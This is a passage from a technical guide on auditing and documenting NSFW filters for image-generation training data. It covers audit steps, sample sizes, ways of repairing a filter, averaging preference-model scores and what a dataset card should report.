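Weights can also lose their effect over long training. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) varied the relative weight of two classes from 1:256 to 256:1. The weights clearly changed standard neural networks early in training, but after enough training most of the networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameter values, restored some of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025)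 repeated the experiments with broadly the same result. These networks were classifiers, which can learn to label every training example correctly. Once they do, the weights have little left to change. Image generators don't reach that point, and the CelebA results show that weights can still affect a trained diffusion model.

An overall improvement can hide new errors. In simulations with classifiers, *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found that reweighting can shift errors onto smaller groups in which the condition to be detected is more common. The paper recommends checking each group's error rate as well as measures of equality between groups. For an image generator, the equivalent would be to check how well the model draws older women as well as how often it draws them.

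### An audit, step by step

The correction for DALL·E 2 was possible because OpenAI still had the unfiltered data. A curator who wants to measure a filter's errors has to prepare before deleting anything. Material that is illegal to possess has to go first, since nobody may keep it even for an audit. The rest of the audit can follow this order:

1. Save every score, along with a random sample of the rejected images. A billion scores take up only about 4 gigabytes.
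2. Label a random sample of images from every band of scores, including the lowest.
3. Compare pass rates by caption word and by class, and where the law allows it, by inferred gender, age or race.
4. Look at images just above and just below the threshold.
5. Repeat the comparison of pass rates at a second threshold.
6. Run a second detector on a random sample of the pool, and label the images on which the two disagree.

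The invented results below show what a curator can learn from labels in every score band. A detector has scored a million images, and the curator discards those scoring 0.5 or more.

| Score | Images | Labelled | NSFW among those labelled | Estimated NSFW images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 900,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1–0.3 | 60,000 | 500 | 5 | 600 |
| 0.3–0.5 | 20,000 | 500 | 50 | 2,000 |
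| 0.5–0.7 | 10,000 | 500 | 150 | 3,000 |
| 0.7–1 | 10,000 | 500 | 400 | 8,000 |

The filter catches an estimated 11,000 of 13,600 NSFW images, a recall of 81%, and wrongly discards 9,000 acceptable ones. But the estimate of zero for the lowest band is uncertain, because finding no NSFW images among 1,000 is compatible with a true share of 0.3%. In a band this large, that share would amount to 2,700 images and lower recall to 67%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the images the detector scores as safest, which an audit of borderline cases would not include.

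Counting keywords in captions is the quickest way to compare groups. OpenAI counted a handful of keywords across hundreds of millions of captions in a few minutes. For images whose captions don't mention the people in them, a vision-language model can supply rough labels. Aubin and colleagues used one to label about 5 million MONET images for gender, age, skin tone, cultural origin and other traits. They told the model to base every label on visual evidence, to answer "unknown" where the evidence was insufficient, and not to infer a culture from colours alone. They found that European and North American settings dominated, medium skin tones were more common than light or dark ones, children and older people were scarce, and men and women were roughly balanced.

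Aubin and colleagues audited only the finished dataset, so their results can't show which of these imbalances the filters caused. A curator could calculate each group's pass rate by applying the same prompt to a sample of the unfiltered pool. With 500 images in each group, a gap between pass rates of 95% and 90% has a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points, so detecting smaller gaps requires larger samples. Inferring race or sexual orientation from photographs also raises legal problems in some places, such as the European Union, where the law restricts the processing of data that reveals either.

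Rerunning the audit at a second threshold shows how much the results depend on the first. In the invented pool, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would bring back 7,000 acceptable images and 3,000 NSFW ones. If most of the 7,000 showed women, the curator would know that the old threshold had mainly affected images of women. The second detector should have a different design from the first. LAION's detector and the Stable Diffusion checker both depend on CLIP vectors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between LAION's detector and NudeNet.

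### How many survivors to label

Curators often label a random sample of the images that passed the filter and find nothing wrong. If a share p of the survivors is NSFW, the probability of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives, for small p,

p ≈ 3 / n.

If a random sample of n labeled images contains no NSFW images, the true NSFW share is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A bound of 0.05% therefore requires 3 / 0.0005 = 6,000 labeled images, none of them NSFW.

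| Random survivors labelled, none NSFW | True share is below | Possible NSFW images per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 50,000 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 5,000 |

If the sample contains one NSFW image, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so 6,000 labels would support a bound of 0.08%, and a bound of 0.05% would take about 9,500. If labellers find no NSFW images but would miss one in ten, the curator needs about 6,700 labels to reach 0.05%.

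The sample must also be random. The nearest-neighbour check that Aubin and colleagues ran on MONET is good for finding a cluster of missed images, but it doesn't provide a bound for the whole dataset.

### Repairing the filter

An audit may show that the filter itself needs changing. Each remedy fixes a particular kind of error, and some create new work or risks.

| Remedy | Suitable when | Main cost |
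|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | The filter thinned out a group but left many examples | Repeated images, and a classifier that is hard to tune |
| Separate thresholds for classes | Scores mean different things for photographs, paintings or other classes | Labels for every class |
| Narrower categories | A broad filter removes content that the curator would accept | A definition, a detector and a test for each category |
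| Human review near the threshold | Most errors have middling scores | Labour and exposure to disturbing images |
| Averaging preference scores | The models have opposite biases | Several models have to score every image |
| Publishing scores | Users need different thresholds | Harmful images stay in circulation |

Narrower categories, like those OpenAI adopted for DALL·E 3, can let through unwanted content that fits none of them.

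In the invented audit, the bands from 0.3 to 0.7 contain 30,000 images, which people could review in about 83 hours at ten seconds each. If they made no mistakes, missed NSFW images would fall from 2,600 to 600 and lost acceptable images from 9,000 to 2,000. For a billion images with the same distribution of scores, the review would take 83,000 hours, so the curator would have to choose a narrower band or review only groups with low pass rates. Review near the threshold would also miss harmless images with very high scores, such as an ordinary portrait of a woman if LAION's detector gave it 0.95.

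### Combining preference scores

Averaging the rankings of several preference models can reduce a bias that only some of them have. Suppose one model ranks four images A, B, C, D and another ranks them D, B, C, A. B has the best average rank, 2, even though neither model ranked it first. A and D both average 2.5, and C averages 3.

In an extended version of their study of models that fill in missing parts of pictures, Shen and colleagues found that training with HPSv2 led to brighter, busier and more colourful pictures than training with PickScore. They traced this to the human choices behind the scores. In a sample of 1,000 pairs from the HPSv2 data, GPT-4 rated the preferred images 4.1 points higher for colour on average, while in the PickScore data the difference was −0.2. This explains why HPSv2 gives vivid colours higher scores, but it doesn't show that PickScore marks them down, because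 colour might have no effect on the scores of a model trained on those pairs.

The table shows GPT-4's ratings, out of 100, for two models on the study's main test, before and after training on pairs of high- and low-scoring pictures.

| Score used to choose the pairs | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 84.2 |
| Average rank from nine models | 82.2 | 84.6 |

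The average came close to the better single score for both models, so it is a safe default for a curator who doesn't know which score suits a generator. The evidence is weaker for FLUX.1 Fill than for BrushNet. When the team repeated GPT-4's ratings of the original FLUX.1 Fill, the ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so the gains in the last column are barely larger than the noise. On a second test of FLUX.1 Fill, five of the nine single scores beat the average. GPT-4 agreed with people's choices only 86% of the time.

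Adding more models to the average doesn't always help. With tuned training settings, averaging all nine models gave ratings of 83.1 for BrushNet and 87.6 for FLUX.1 Fill. When Shen and colleagues kept those settings but dropped VQAScore, the ratings rose to 83.7 and 89.0. But GPT-4's ratings were based 40% on looks and only 30% on matching the text, so the increase doesn't justify dropping VQAScore for a curator who cares mostly about text match.

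Averaging the models' rankings cannot cancel a bias that the models share. Shen and colleagues tried a different training objective based on the averaged rankings and found that it amplified the models' common preferences, so they gave more weight to CLIPScore and another model that hadn't learned from human choices. Portraits call for caution because Mannering and colleagues found that attractiveness was the strongest influence on four of five preference models. If every model ranks the most attractive face first, the average will too. Correcting each score for attractiveness before ranking the images would address this bias more directly.

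### Publishing scores instead of deleting images

A curator can also leave the decision to users. *DiffusionDB* includes an NSFW score for every image and prompt, and users choose their own thresholds. Images that Stable Diffusion's built-in filter had already blurred have a score of 2, which is outside the detector's normal range, so any threshold up to 1 removes them. The developers tested their method for recognising blurred images on 50,000 examples and found no errors.

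Releasing filter scores for every image, including rejected ones, lets users find and reverse wrong flags. A researcher who studies nude painting can keep images that others would discard, and an auditor can calculate pass rates for any group. Scores for only the images that passed, like those released with MONET, are less useful because they don't show what the filter removed.

If a dataset scores harmful images instead of removing them, they remain available to anyone who skips the filter. The *DiffusionDB* team found prompts that put female celebrities in sexual contexts, and described some as potential non-consensual pornography. The developers provide a form for reporting harmful images and remove the ones people report, but they can't delete copies that others have already downloaded.

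Curators must remove material that is illegal to possess, whatever they decide about the rest, and publishing a score next to its link could help people find it. Aubin and colleagues kept LAION images only if they also appeared in Re-LAION, a version of the dataset that LAION had revised to fix safety problems. This removed 1.29 million images, slightly more than the three NSFW detectors later removed. The check covered only LAION images, so the team had to rely on other filters for its remaining sources.

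As a compromise, a curator can publish a row for each rejected image with its score, broad subject and reason for rejection, but without the picture or a link. Outsiders could then compare pass rates but could not check whether any single rejection was correct, so the curator would still need to publish error rates from a labelled sample.

### What the dataset card should state

A dataset card is the document that tells users what a collection contains and how its makers built it. For a filtered dataset, it should include:

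- the sources and size of the unfiltered pool, and the number of images that each filter removed, in order
- the written definition of what the curator meant to remove
- the name and version of every scorer, its threshold, and the exact rule, such as which classes the curator added together or whether any one detector could reject an image
- the estimated false positive and false negative rates, with the number of labels, the way the curator chose the sample and the people who labelled it
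- pass rates for the groups that the curator compared, how the curator identified those groups, and which groups the audit did not cover
- for generated images, how many attempts each prompt needed
- any weights or other corrections, and the largest weight
- what happened to the rejected images and their scores, how the curator handled illegal material, and how people can have an image removed

The MONET documentation from Aubin and colleagues is a good model for the first of these. It traces the collection from 121.1 million merged images to 103.8 million, with a count for each stage, and lists how many images were removed from each stock photo site. Aubin and colleagues also state that the result does not represent the web, that the cautious NSFW filters may have discarded safe images, and that people have not checked most of the automatic labels. But they give only one total for the three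 NSFW detectors and don't estimate how many of the images those detectors removed were acceptable.

The card needs a new version whenever the filter changes. Otherwise, it may still list an old threshold, as the card for Stable Diffusion 2.1 did.

The documentation should not call the dataset "safe" without naming the detector used, or promise that models trained on the data will be safe. Friedrich and colleagues trained an image generator only on images that had passed all four of their detectors, and it still produced unsafe pictures.
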